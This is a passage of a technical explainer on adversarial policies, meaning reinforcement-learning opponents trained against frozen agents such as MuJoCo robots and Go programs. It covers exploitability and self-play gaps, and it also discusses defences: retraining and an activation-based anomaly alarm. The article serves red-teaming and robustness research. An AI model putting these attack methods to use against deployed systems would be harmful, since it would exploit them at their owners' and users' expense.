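# Adversarial policies: training an opponent by reinforcement learning to find the weaknesses of a fixed AI system

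## How a learned opponent tests a fixed agent

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that one artificial agent learns solely to make another, already trained agent fail. Researchers let the attacking agent (the adversary) interact with the trained one (the victim) many thousands or millions of times, without changing the victim. The adversary earns a reward whenever the victim fails, so it gradually learns behaviour that causes failure. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated robots that competed in simple sports. Others have since used it against Go programs stronger than any human, and against systems that don't play games in the ordinary sense, such as malware detectors and language models. An enemy can use the method to find an exploit, and the system's owner can use it to find the exploit first, which is known as red teaming.

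### Reinforcement learning and the two-player game

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, without being told which action was correct. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The goal is to maximize the discounted sum of rewards over time, in which a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. The standard model of this problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

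An MDP has room for one decision-maker. For two, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the stochastic game in 1953, now often called a Markov game. Gleave and colleagues write it as

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)),$$

with $\alpha$ for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim. $S$ is the set of states. $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to each player. The transition function $T$ takes a state and a pair of actions, one from each player, and gives a probability for every possible next state. $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are the two players' rewards. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$. Games with alternating turns, like chess, fit the same scheme: the player whose turn it is not simply has nothing to choose.

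Reinforcement learning is hard when two agents learn at the same time. Each agent's best action depends on what the other does, and the other keeps changing, so what an agent learned in earlier games may no longer be correct.

### What freezing the victim does

Suppose the game is in state $s$ and the adversary picks action $a_\alpha$. What happens next still depends on the victim's action $a_\nu$. If the victim follows a fixed policy $\pi_\nu$, though, that action is only a random draw from a distribution that depends on $s$ and never changes. Averaging over the draw gives the chance of reaching each next state $s'$:

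$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

The left-hand side contains a state, one action and a next state, which is all that an MDP's transition function contains. The victim has become part of the environment, on the same footing as gravity or friction in a robot simulator. The reward goes the same way. In the notation of Gleave and colleagues the adversary faces the single-player problem $M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$, where

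$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s),$$

and it looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ that maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big).$$

Any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm can now run on the problem without modification. The adversary has to learn by playing, because even an attacker who knows the rules of the game perfectly does not know $T_\alpha$, which depends on the victim's policy, and the attacker cannot read that policy.

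If the victim has a memory, as many neural-network policies do, its next action depends on earlier events as well as on $s$. The reduction still holds if the victim's memory is counted as part of the state, but the adversary usually cannot observe that part.

A fixed agent is not necessarily beatable. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts Shapley's proof that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game has a pair of fixed policies from which neither player gains by deviating. An agent with such a policy could publish it in full, never update it, and still lose nothing on average to even the best opponent. The search tests how far a particular trained network falls short of such a policy.

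### Best response and exploitability

Two definitions make the shortfall precise. Write $v(\pi, \sigma)$ for the average score of the victim's policy $\pi$ against an opponent's policy $\sigma$ in a zero-sum game. The best response to $\pi$ is the opponent that holds it to the lowest score:

$$b(\pi) = \arg\min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma).$$

The value of the game, $v^*$, is the score that perfect play guarantees against anyone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that finite zero-sum games have such a value. The exploitability of $\pi$ is the gap between the two:

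$$v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)).$$

A perfect policy has exploitability zero. When the two seats differ, as when one player moves first, researchers usually measure the gap in both seats and take the average. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that the unknown $v^*$ then cancels, because one player's game value is the negative of the other's, so researchers can measure exploitability without solving the game. They also explain that the best response is the optimal policy in the single-agent environment that the victim's fixed policy creates. A learning algorithm that trains against the victim is therefore searching for the best response.

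Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Perfect play is to choose each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. A victim that leans slightly towards rock might play rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Against this victim, each of the adversary's three moves has a fixed average score.

| Adversary always plays | Wins | Draws | Losses | Adversary's average score |
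|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.10 |
| Scissors | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.10 |

Mixing the levers only averages the three scores, so constant paper is the best response and the victim's exploitability is 0.10 a game.

If the attacker's search finds only constant rock, the attacker measures a score of 0, as any strategy would against a perfect player, even though the victim is as exploitable as before. Any adversary the attacker finds does at most as well as the best response, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness at least that large exists, but a failed attack does not prove the victim is safe, because it shows only that this algorithm found nothing within this budget. Even the lower bound is an estimate from a finite number of games. Against the victim above, constant paper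 needs roughly 280 games before its edge of 0.10 is two standard errors above zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, one can find the best response to a fixed policy by checking all three moves. Finding an exact best response in a larger game requires a pass through the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and out of the question for the no-limit version ($10^{160}$) or for Go ($10^{170}$). Evaluations now routinely use learned opponents instead. *NashPG* (2025), which proposes a training method for two-player games, reports exact exploitability for small games. For its larger ones, it trains a new opponent from scratch against the fixed policy at each checkpoint, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. *GARIP* (2026) also estimates exploitability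 with a fresh PPO opponent. In both papers, a low estimate may reflect either a robust policy or a poor exploiter, as it would with an attacker that always plays rock.

Exploitability also doesn't show how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability because both lose every game to their best response, but the first is a much better player. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how hard the exploit was to learn, for instance by measuring how much training it took. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, similarly track the adversary's training and playing time alongside its win rate, partly to rule out an "attack" that consists of training an ordinary player for longer than the victim.

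All of this assumes a zero-sum game. Gleave and colleagues study only such games because in a partly cooperative activity like driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable. A careful driver who yields to others will lose out to someone who takes advantage of this, but the loss doesn't show that the careful driver made a mistake.

### Self-play and why it can leave holes

Most of the strongest game-playing agents learned by self-play, that is, by playing against themselves or their own earlier versions. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to expose easily discovered exploits, which training then removes. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to unexploitable play, but the forms used to train large neural networks have no such guarantee.

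Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain both why self-play works and where it breaks. Let $\phi(v, w)$ measure how well agent $v$ does against agent $w$, positive for a win and negative for a loss. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and results follow the ratings:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

The Elo system in chess adds a twist by passing the difference in ratings through an S-shaped curve to get a probability of winning. Under that model a fixed training partner soon stops being useful. Once the learner is far better it wins almost every game whatever it does, the curve is flat, and the results no longer tell it how to improve. Self-play solves this by replacing the opponent as the learner gets better:

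$$v_{t+1} \leftarrow \text{improve}(v_t \text{ against } v_t).$$

The scheme assumes that if $v_{t+1}$ beats $v_t$, it also beats $v_{t-1}$ and every earlier version. This is true when a single rating determines which agent wins, but not in rock-paper-scissors. If the first agent always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each agent beats its predecessor in every game, so a chart of results against the previous version shows perfect progress, even though every agent would lose every game to an opponent that always plays the right fixed move.

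A game is non-transitive when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Few games are wholly transitive or wholly non-transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between parametrised agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, where "cyclic" means that each agent's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others. The size of the cyclic part among strong players of a real game has to be measured. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted cycles of length three in game records from two online chess servers. It found such cycles, and the data had the shape that game theorists call a spinning top, in which strategies form layers of similar strength and the cycles run within a layer. In Go, Wang and colleagues trained adversaries that beat a superhuman program but lose to most amateurs. This result counts against an argument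 they cite from Czarnecki and others, that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises.

In theory, self-play can be fixed with fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier policies instead of the latest one. The exploitability of that average tends to zero. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) describe the drawbacks in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*: each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, many rounds may be needed, and the guarantee applies to the average of the policies, so the last network trained may still be exploitable.

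Rudolph and colleagues then tested whether the theory holds in practice, and mostly it did not. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games of hidden information, including a version of liar's dice and variants of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. Across 7,000 training runs, ordinary algorithms such as PPO, trained in self-play without a convergence guarantee, were no more exploitable than the methods derived from fictitious play and its relatives. The researchers think earlier comparisons may have used poor settings, including too little encouragement to play randomly. They caution that five games, four of them alike, do not settle the general question, and that all runs stopped at 10 million steps.

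The objection to self-play is that it doesn't guarantee a good outcome, not that the outcome will be bad. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similarly mixed results in the fighting game Street Fighter. Agents from two-player training methods, including methods that maintain a population of opponents, were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained in single-player mode. However, a PPO adversary learned to beat every one of these two-player agents more than half the time, so none had reached equilibrium. How far each agent was from equilibrium depends on how far the adversary's win rate exceeded half.

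To find weaknesses that self-play missed, an attacker trains an adversary against the frozen victim instead of a copy of itself. In Wang and colleagues' version, called victim-play, the adversary learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit the victim, not to imitate it. Gleave and colleagues suggest this can work because self-play may settle into a local equilibrium, where no small change of policy helps either side. An adversary that starts from random weights is probably far from that equilibrium, and it can find very different policies that the victim's training partner could not reach through small improvements.

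An adversary that beats the victim may simply be a better player. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues look for a baseline opponent that loses to the victim but beats the adversary. If the three form this non-transitive cycle, the adversary's wins must come from something particular to the victim.

### What the attacker can see

How much an attack proves about danger in practice depends partly on what the attacker needed. Gleave and colleagues assume black-box access, which means the attacker can play against the victim as often as it likes and see its actions, but cannot inspect its network. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their attack as requiring no access to the victim's observations, actions or rewards. That is fair if "access" means reading or changing them from the inside, though the attacker still has to play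 the games and find out who won.

With gray-box access, which Wang and colleagues assume, the attacker can also feed the victim's network any input and read the output. This matters most for an adversary that plans ahead, because to judge a move it needs the victim's likely reply in positions that may never come up in the game. It can get those replies by running the network on those positions. In card games, Timbers and colleagues' adversary uses the same access to estimate which cards the victim holds, based on how likely the victim's policy would have been to act as it did with each possible hand. Anyone who can run a copy of the victim has gray-box access, which includes attackers of all open-source systems and many commercial ones.

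White-box access also gives the attacker the victim's weights and internal activations. The attacker could then calculate which changes to an input would most affect the victim's choice, or start its own network as a copy of the victim's. Wang and colleagues did not allow themselves to copy the victim's network, and started theirs from random weights.

An attacker who has played no practice games against the real target can train against a different system and hope that the exploit transfers. Wang and colleagues describe this as an extreme case of a black-box attack.

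### Acting in the world and altering the input

Adversarial policies came after an older line of work in which the attacker tampers with what the victim observes. Image classifiers were the first target: researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it. From 2017 several groups did the same to reinforcement learning agents that act on images. The perturbation can itself come from a trained attacker. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents that act from camera images, gives the objective for one such method:

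$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta_t \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $r_t$ is the victim's reward, $\phi$ is the set of weights of the attacker's network, and $\delta_t$ is the attacker's change to the victim's observation at step $t$. The constraint lets each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$. This problem is very close in structure to the one above, since both use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to drive down a frozen victim's score. But a perturbation attacker edits the victim's input, so the victim responds to a scene that does not exist, while an adversarial policy makes moves that the rules allow any player to make, and the victim observes those moves accurately.

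Gleave and colleagues argue that an attacker who can only act in the shared environment is often more realistic than one who can directly alter what the victim observes. A pedestrian can step into the road in front of a driverless car but cannot add noise to chosen pixels in its camera or make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival program's data feed but cannot alter the record of other people's orders. Wang and colleagues make a related point about an attack on Go programs that added two stones to the board. They point out that an attacker who can force an opponent's moves has simpler ways to win, such as making it resign. An attacker restricted to legal actions can produce only the observations that those actions lead to, but if the attack succeeds, the system's owner cannot blame a corrupted sensor.

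### Why a victim that stays still is realistic

Gleave and colleagues assume that the agent under attack never adapts, which may seem to favor the attacker. They defend this assumption on the grounds that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults after testing.

Aviation regulators have written this distinction into their plans. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024 by the FAA, the United States aviation regulator, separates "learned AI", which is static in operation and goes through safety assurance before use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. It treats learning AI as a research topic. Manufacturers may collect data in flight and train a new version on it, but each new version has to pass assurance again. EASA (2026), the equivalent agency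 in Europe, opened a consultation on a proposal to extend its technical guidance on AI to reinforcement learning and to operations that don't require a human user to be present. Industry practice appears similar, at least by its own account. A speaker in *Certifying the Future*, a trade-press article from Autonomy Global, describes avionics that learn offline, never on the aircraft, and respond the same way every time.

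The predictability that makes certification manageable also makes an exploit repeatable. An attacker who finds a situation in which a deterministic, frozen system loses can recreate it at will against every copy in service. Regular updates shorten the period in which the exploit works, but the FAA notes that the need to assure each update limits how often a manufacturer can release one.

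## Simulated robots that fall without being touched

The first adversarial policies competed against robots in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. For *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had built several two-player contests in MuJoCo, trained agents to play them and released the trained networks. Gleave and colleagues used those networks as their victims. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said one reason for attacking someone else's agents was that nobody could object that the attackers had trained their victims badly.

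### The games and the victims

The robots have one of two bodies. The humanoid has 17 powered joints and must balance on two legs. The "ant" has eight powered joints and, despite its name, four legs. Gleave and colleagues used four games:

- You Shall Not Pass: a humanoid runner wins by crossing a finish line, and a humanoid blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there.
- Kick and Defend: a penalty shootout. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided it has stayed close to the goal.
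- Sumo Humans: two humanoids share a round arena, and a player wins by remaining on its feet after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants: the same contest between two ants.

Each player receives a list of numbers instead of camera images. The numbers give the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

The eleven victims were one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ants. They had trained in pairs by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, each a single round of observing and acting. Early in training, the agents earned small rewards for basic skills such as standing and walking. Later, only the result of the contest earned a reward. Bansal and colleagues found that if agents always faced their partner's newest version, one of the pair pulled ahead early and the other never caught up, so they had each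 agent play randomly chosen older versions instead.

These agents were robust by the standards of the time. Bansal and colleagues put a humanoid sumo wrestler in a simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training. At the weakest force they tried, it stayed upright for 372 timesteps on average, against 179 for an agent trained only to walk. But they also noticed that after very long training, some agents became good against one type of opponent and did worse against opponents from other training runs. Gleave and colleagues reply that the victims they attacked were not merely fitted to one training partner, because they beat a range of opponents.

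### How the adversary learned

Each adversary trained from random weights against one frozen victim for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of what the victim had needed. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The reported win rates are from the best of five such runs, so a full attack took closer to 100 million timesteps, or 7% to 15% of the victim's training. Gleave and colleagues had also tried 100 combinations of training settings on two of the games. Even so, an attacker could do all of this without a large computing budget.

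The learning algorithm was PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues. In each round, the current policy plays for a while, and PPO then estimates an "advantage" for each action taken, which is how much better the game went afterwards than it usually does from that position. It adjusts the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Choosing how much to change the policy is difficult because the data describe only the policy that produced them. Several passes over the same data can change the policy so much that it performs far worse than before.

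PPO limits the change. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the action taken at step $t$ under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one, and let $\hat{A}_t$ be the estimated advantage. The algorithm maximizes the average over the sample of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. Gleave and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If an action turned out well, raising its probability improves the objective until the action is 1.2 times as likely as before, and there is nothing to gain beyond that. If it turned out badly, the gain from making it rarer stops at 0.8 times. The minimum keeps the full penalty for actions whose probability has moved in the wrong direction, so the algorithm can still correct those. Schulman and colleagues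 tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without it the average was −0.39, because in one task the policy ended up much worse than random.

Gleave and colleagues ran eight copies of the game in parallel and updated the adversary every 16,384 timesteps, about 1,200 times in total. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes the same clipped PPO formula as its starting point.

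The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Gleave told Filan that he had expected this to fail, since a beginner facing a capable opponent has few wins to learn from. His co-author Michael Dennis kept trying.

The adversary's reward also differed from the one used to train the victims' usual opponents. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker that stopped the runner its full reward if it was still standing at the end, and nothing if it had fallen over. Their goalies earned bonuses for touching the ball and for finishing upright, which made the defending look more realistic. The adversary had no reason to stay upright unless the rules of the game required it. The victims had therefore probably met few opponents that lay down on purpose, so some of their weakness may come from the original rewards as well as from self-play.

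### What the adversaries did

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary drops to the ground, contorts its limbs and never stands up or touches the runner, yet the runner fails to cross the line in 86% of games. A normal blocker from the original training stops the runner in 47%. The adversarial goalie in Kick and Defend also collapses and doesn't try to save the ball. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes one kicker stamping its feet, waving an arm and falling over.

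In Sumo Humans, an adversary that falls loses at once, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of its games against the other two, less often than normal opponents did.

The table gives win rates for the three humanoid games. For games with several victims, the first two columns are for the victim against which the attack had middling success.

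| Game | Adversary | Normal opponent | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 47% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 93% | 80% | as high as 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 63% | 71% | under 1% |

In Sumo Ants the attack mostly failed, and the adversary won at most 12% of games.

In the sumo games, Bansal and colleagues called a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues changed this to a loss for the player that fell, so an attacker could win without contact. The change helped the attacker less than it might seem, because the original training penalized both players as much for a draw as for a defeat. The victims therefore already had a strong incentive not to fall on their own.

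The attack did best in games where the adversary wins by default if the victim does nothing useful, as a goalie does when the kicker fails to score. Gleave told Filan that his team tried training both kickers and goalies in early experiments, then concentrated on goalies because they worked slightly better. He suspected that an adversarial kicker exists but would be harder to train, because it would have to confuse the goalie and then get up and score.

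*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent re-implementation by Safe RL Team, found a similar pattern with somewhat lower numbers. Its adversary won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass, again from the ground, and failed against all four ants. Its results in Sumo Humans varied even more between victims, from 12% to 70%.

### Is it enough to be strange?

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently unfamiliar opponent would affect the victim as the adversary does when it writhes on the floor. They replaced the adversary with an opponent that moved at random and with a limp one that exerted no force. In You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, these opponents won less than 1% of the time. The runner can evidently get past a body on the floor, even a twitching one, so the adversary must be doing something more specific than behaving strangely.

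Kick and Defend gives weaker evidence. Random and motionless goalies won as many as 30% to 50% of games, because a kicker that misses an open goal still loses. The adversary won 93%, well above that, but the kicker would have lost some of those games even to a motionless goalie.

Gleave told Filan that the team also continued training a normal opponent, which already won many of its games, against the frozen victim with the same method. It got no better, so practice against a victim that never changes does not seem to be enough to explain the adversary's improvement. The result also fits the idea that self-play had settled into a local equilibrium.

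### Blindfolding the victim

The strongest evidence about how the attack works comes from a victim that cannot see its opponent. Gleave and colleagues created this "masked" victim by leaving its network unchanged but replacing the numbers that describe the opponent's joints with fixed values typical of the start of a game. If the adversary were winning by getting in the way, the mask would make the victim do worse.

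In You Shall Not Pass, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary when its view of the opponent was masked, and 14% when it was not. Against a normal blocker, the mask hurt the runner, as expected, raising the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. The runner is therefore physically able to cross the line against the adversary, but fails because of what it observes of the adversary's body. This shows that accurate observations of legal moves can do as much damage as tampering with the input.

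These results also form a cycle. The masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the ordinary runner, the ordinary runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. The cycle has four members because runners never play other runners. Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that such a cycle is surprising in games modelled on human sports, where professionals reliably beat amateurs.

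The result is less certain outside You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games. The Safe RL Team reproduced the 99% but found that masking did not protect victims in the other games, and that masked victims usually played badly against every opponent. The team attributes this to the way victims in those games receive the opponent's position relative to their own. If the mask holds those numbers fixed while the victim moves, the opponent appears to move with it. The team believes that the original experiment corrected for this. If so, the two results are compatible, but the masked-victim test outside You Shall Not Pass still depends on how the experimenter builds the mask.

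The test also doesn't identify which feature of the adversary's posture matters, or why the runner's network reacts to it so badly.

### Ants and humanoids

Theoretical work on image classifiers had suggested that inputs with more dimensions are easier to attack, because an attacker can change them in more directions. Gleave and colleagues proposed that, similarly, a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of its input. In the two sumo games, the adversary won up to 88% of matches with a humanoid body, whose posture gives the victim 24 numbers, but no more than 12% with an ant body, whose posture gives 15.

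The comparison is consistent with the hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because the two bodies differ in more important ways than the number of joints, as Gleave acknowledged to Filan. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and it stays up even if it pushes on its joints with constant force, while a humanoid is always close to falling. A confused ant may therefore make a harmless mistake. Filan suggested having an adversarial ant wrestle a humanoid victim, which would change what the victim observes without changing how stable its body is. Gleave liked the idea, but OpenAI had released no agents trained for that match, so the team would have had to train its own.

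Evidence from other settings suggests that an attack doesn't require a large input. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a deliberately small, fully observed world in which a robot shares the space with a simulated human. The study trained five robots and then three adversarial humans against each. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner and the robot froze. These robots had trained only with humans who moved at random, so they were easier targets than agents from self-play. By contrast, the agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) played Atari games, where an attacker who alters the image can change thousands of pixel values. The adversarial blocker succeeded with a few dozen joint positions. A larger input may make an attack easier, but in the sumo games its effect can't be separated from that of balance.

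### Inside the victim's network

At each timestep, Gleave and colleagues also recorded 128 of the victim network's activations, the intermediate values it computes between its input and output. They then fitted a statistical model, a mixture of 20 bell-shaped distributions, to the activations from games against one normal opponent. The model gives a likelihood for any new set of activations, which indicates how unusual the network's internal state is when the victim faces a different opponent.

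The adversary produced the least likely activations of any opponent, though those produced by a randomly moving opponent were nearly as unlikely. Other normal opponents produced activations about as likely as those from the opponent used to fit the model, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those from random movement. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, the adversary's were in a separate region and more widely scattered than the rest.

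This confirms that the adversary pushes the victim into states that normal play doesn't reach. But unusual activations alone can't explain the defeat, because random movement produces activations that are nearly as unusual and hardly hurts the victim's performance in You Shall Not Pass. Either the small difference between the two matters a great deal, or the direction of the change in activations matters more than its size, and the likelihoods don't show which.

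Gleave told Filan his guess about the mechanism. In self-play, a kicker could learn that a goalie's posture predicts which way it will dive, and adjust its step accordingly. A goalie in an extreme posture would then trigger an adjustment large enough to upset the kicker's balance. This would fit the masked-victim result and explain why random twitching is mostly harmless. But nobody on the team had traced such a reaction through a network, and Gleave said they did not understand the mechanism well.

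The likelihood model might be useful as an alarm. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a system could switch to a more cautious policy when its activations look abnormal. But their results show that in Sumo Humans, an alarm sensitive enough to catch a random opponent would also go off against ordinary opponents.

### Retraining the victim

The obvious fix is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass, training the runner for another 20 million timesteps. A runner trained only against the adversary learned to beat it but lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. A second version played half its games against the adversary and half against a normal opponent, and Gleave reports that it lost only a little of its ordinary skill. In the example in their slides, retraining cut the adversary's win rate from 86% to 11%.

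They then froze the retrained runner and trained a new adversary against it from scratch, which won 88% of games. This adversary tripped the runner up instead of flailing on the ground like the first one. It also won 76% of games against the original runner, which had never trained against any adversary, so its method was not specific to the retrained network.

Gleave takes the change of tactics as a sign that the retrained runner is meaningfully more robust. This view has some merit, since an opponent now has to make contact, which is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. But the best known attack on the retrained runner wins as often as the best known attack on the original, so the measured lower bound on exploitability has not fallen. Retraining removed one weakness, and a second search of the same kind found another. Testing against only the old adversary would have given the defence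 an 89% success rate.

One round of retraining is a limited test. Gleave and colleagues proposed repeating the process, or continually adding new opponents that start from random weights and train for a while against a fixed victim. They expected this to need much more computing power. Later researchers built stronger attackers and defences for the same games.

### Were the victims simply weak?

Gleave and colleagues describe their victims as state of the art, which was fair for simulated humanoids in 2019, but the victims were not very good in absolute terms. Gleave told Filan that they were decent kickers but "not about to win the World Cup". A goalie that doesn't move wins a substantial share of its games against them. The experiment might therefore show only that mediocre agents make mistakes, which would disappear with better training. In the talk *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave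 (2023) said that either the victim is stupid or adversarial attacks are strong.

The robot experiments don't establish whether the victims were capable players with a specific weakness or poor players overall. The masked-victim test shows that the runner had the physical skill to win, but a network that falls over at the sight of a contorted opponent may still be a poor network. There is also no outside standard for skill at these games. The victims can be compared only with other agents from the same training, and nobody knows how close they came to the best possible play. The paper also lists as limitations that the experiments covered one family of games and only victims trained by self-play, and that an adversary's movements very directly affect what its victim observes.

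A better test needs a victim that is indisputably strong, such as one that beats the best human players. If the adversary trained only briefly and loses to players that the victim beats, that would help to show it isn't simply the better player. Gleave added that the victim should also be able to look ahead and check its moves before making them. The robots react immediately, without planning, and the weakness might be limited to systems that act this way.

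In 2020, Gleave told Filan that he expected the attack to work on a state-of-the-art network playing on its own. He expected it to become much harder once the network was combined with the tree search used by the Go program AlphaGo, because the adversary would have to fool a player that can see the consequences of a bad move. He also thought there was a limit to what success would prove, since someone who could wipe his memory after every game and keep playing chess against him would probably find a way to make him reliably do something incredibly stupid. Wang and colleagues later tried the attack on a superhuman Go program and beat it with its search switched on.

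## Stronger attackers and defences in the robot games

The 2019 attack on simulated robots used standard PPO, with a reward only at the end of each game. Later researchers kept the same games and frozen victims but changed how they searched for an adversary. Some gave the adversary feedback during the game, and others gave it more information about the victim. A better search raises the lower bound on a victim's exploitability and is a harder test for any defence.

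### Why exploration is the bottleneck

PPO learns by comparing outcomes. If the adversary loses every game in a batch, the estimated advantages of its actions are little more than noise, and it learns almost nothing from the update. This is a real risk in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo Humans, where an opponent moving at random wins less than 1% of games. Gleave and colleagues updated their adversary every 16,384 timesteps. If a game lasts 500 steps, a batch holds about 33 games, and an adversary with a 1% chance of winning each one would see no wins in 72% of batches. Its progress therefore depends mostly on how soon it happens to find behaviour that wins occasionally.

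A common remedy in reinforcement learning is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations that have been rare so far in training. The adversary then maximizes

$$J(\pi_\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big( r^\alpha_t + \beta\, b(s_t)\big)\right], \qquad b(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $r^\alpha_t$ is the reward from the game itself, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. The first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, so an adversary that loses every game still has something to learn from. A robot's joint positions almost never repeat exactly, so practical versions group similar states together or estimate how densely past visits cover the area around a state.

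The attacker also has to decide whose states to count. Counting the adversary's states encourages it to try new postures, while counting the victim's encourages it to push the victim into positions that are unusual for the victim, which is closer to the aim of the attack. In either case, the policy that maximizes $J$ may not be the one that wins most often. If $\beta$ is too large, the adversary may keep seeking new states when it could be winning. The bonus above shrinks on its own as visits accumulate, but other kinds need the attacker to lower $\beta$ during training.

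### Rewarding changes in the victim's actions

A bonus for novelty doesn't distinguish between new situations that hurt the victim and new situations that don't. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tied the extra reward to the victim's behaviour. They reasoned that a well-trained victim usually chooses a good action, so an adversary that changes the choice will usually make it worse. To the PPO objective they added a second term:

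$$L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda_t \Big( \lVert \hat{a}_\nu^{(t+1)} - a_\nu^{(t+1)} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{o}_\nu^{(t+1)} - o_\nu^{(t+1)} \rVert_1 \Big).$$

Here $o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are the victim's observation and action in a recorded game. The symbols with hats are predictions of what they would have been if the adversary had moved differently one step earlier. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation leads to a large change in its action. Attacks on image classifiers also use small input changes to cause large output changes, but this adversary can change the victim's observation only through its own legal moves.

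The attacker makes these predictions with two additional networks, which learn from the games the adversary plays during training. One predicts the victim's next observation, and the other copies the victim's policy. The copied policy also determines the weight $\lambda_t$. At each step, the attacker calculates how strongly each input affects the copy's output, and raises the weight when the inputs that describe the adversary have the most effect.

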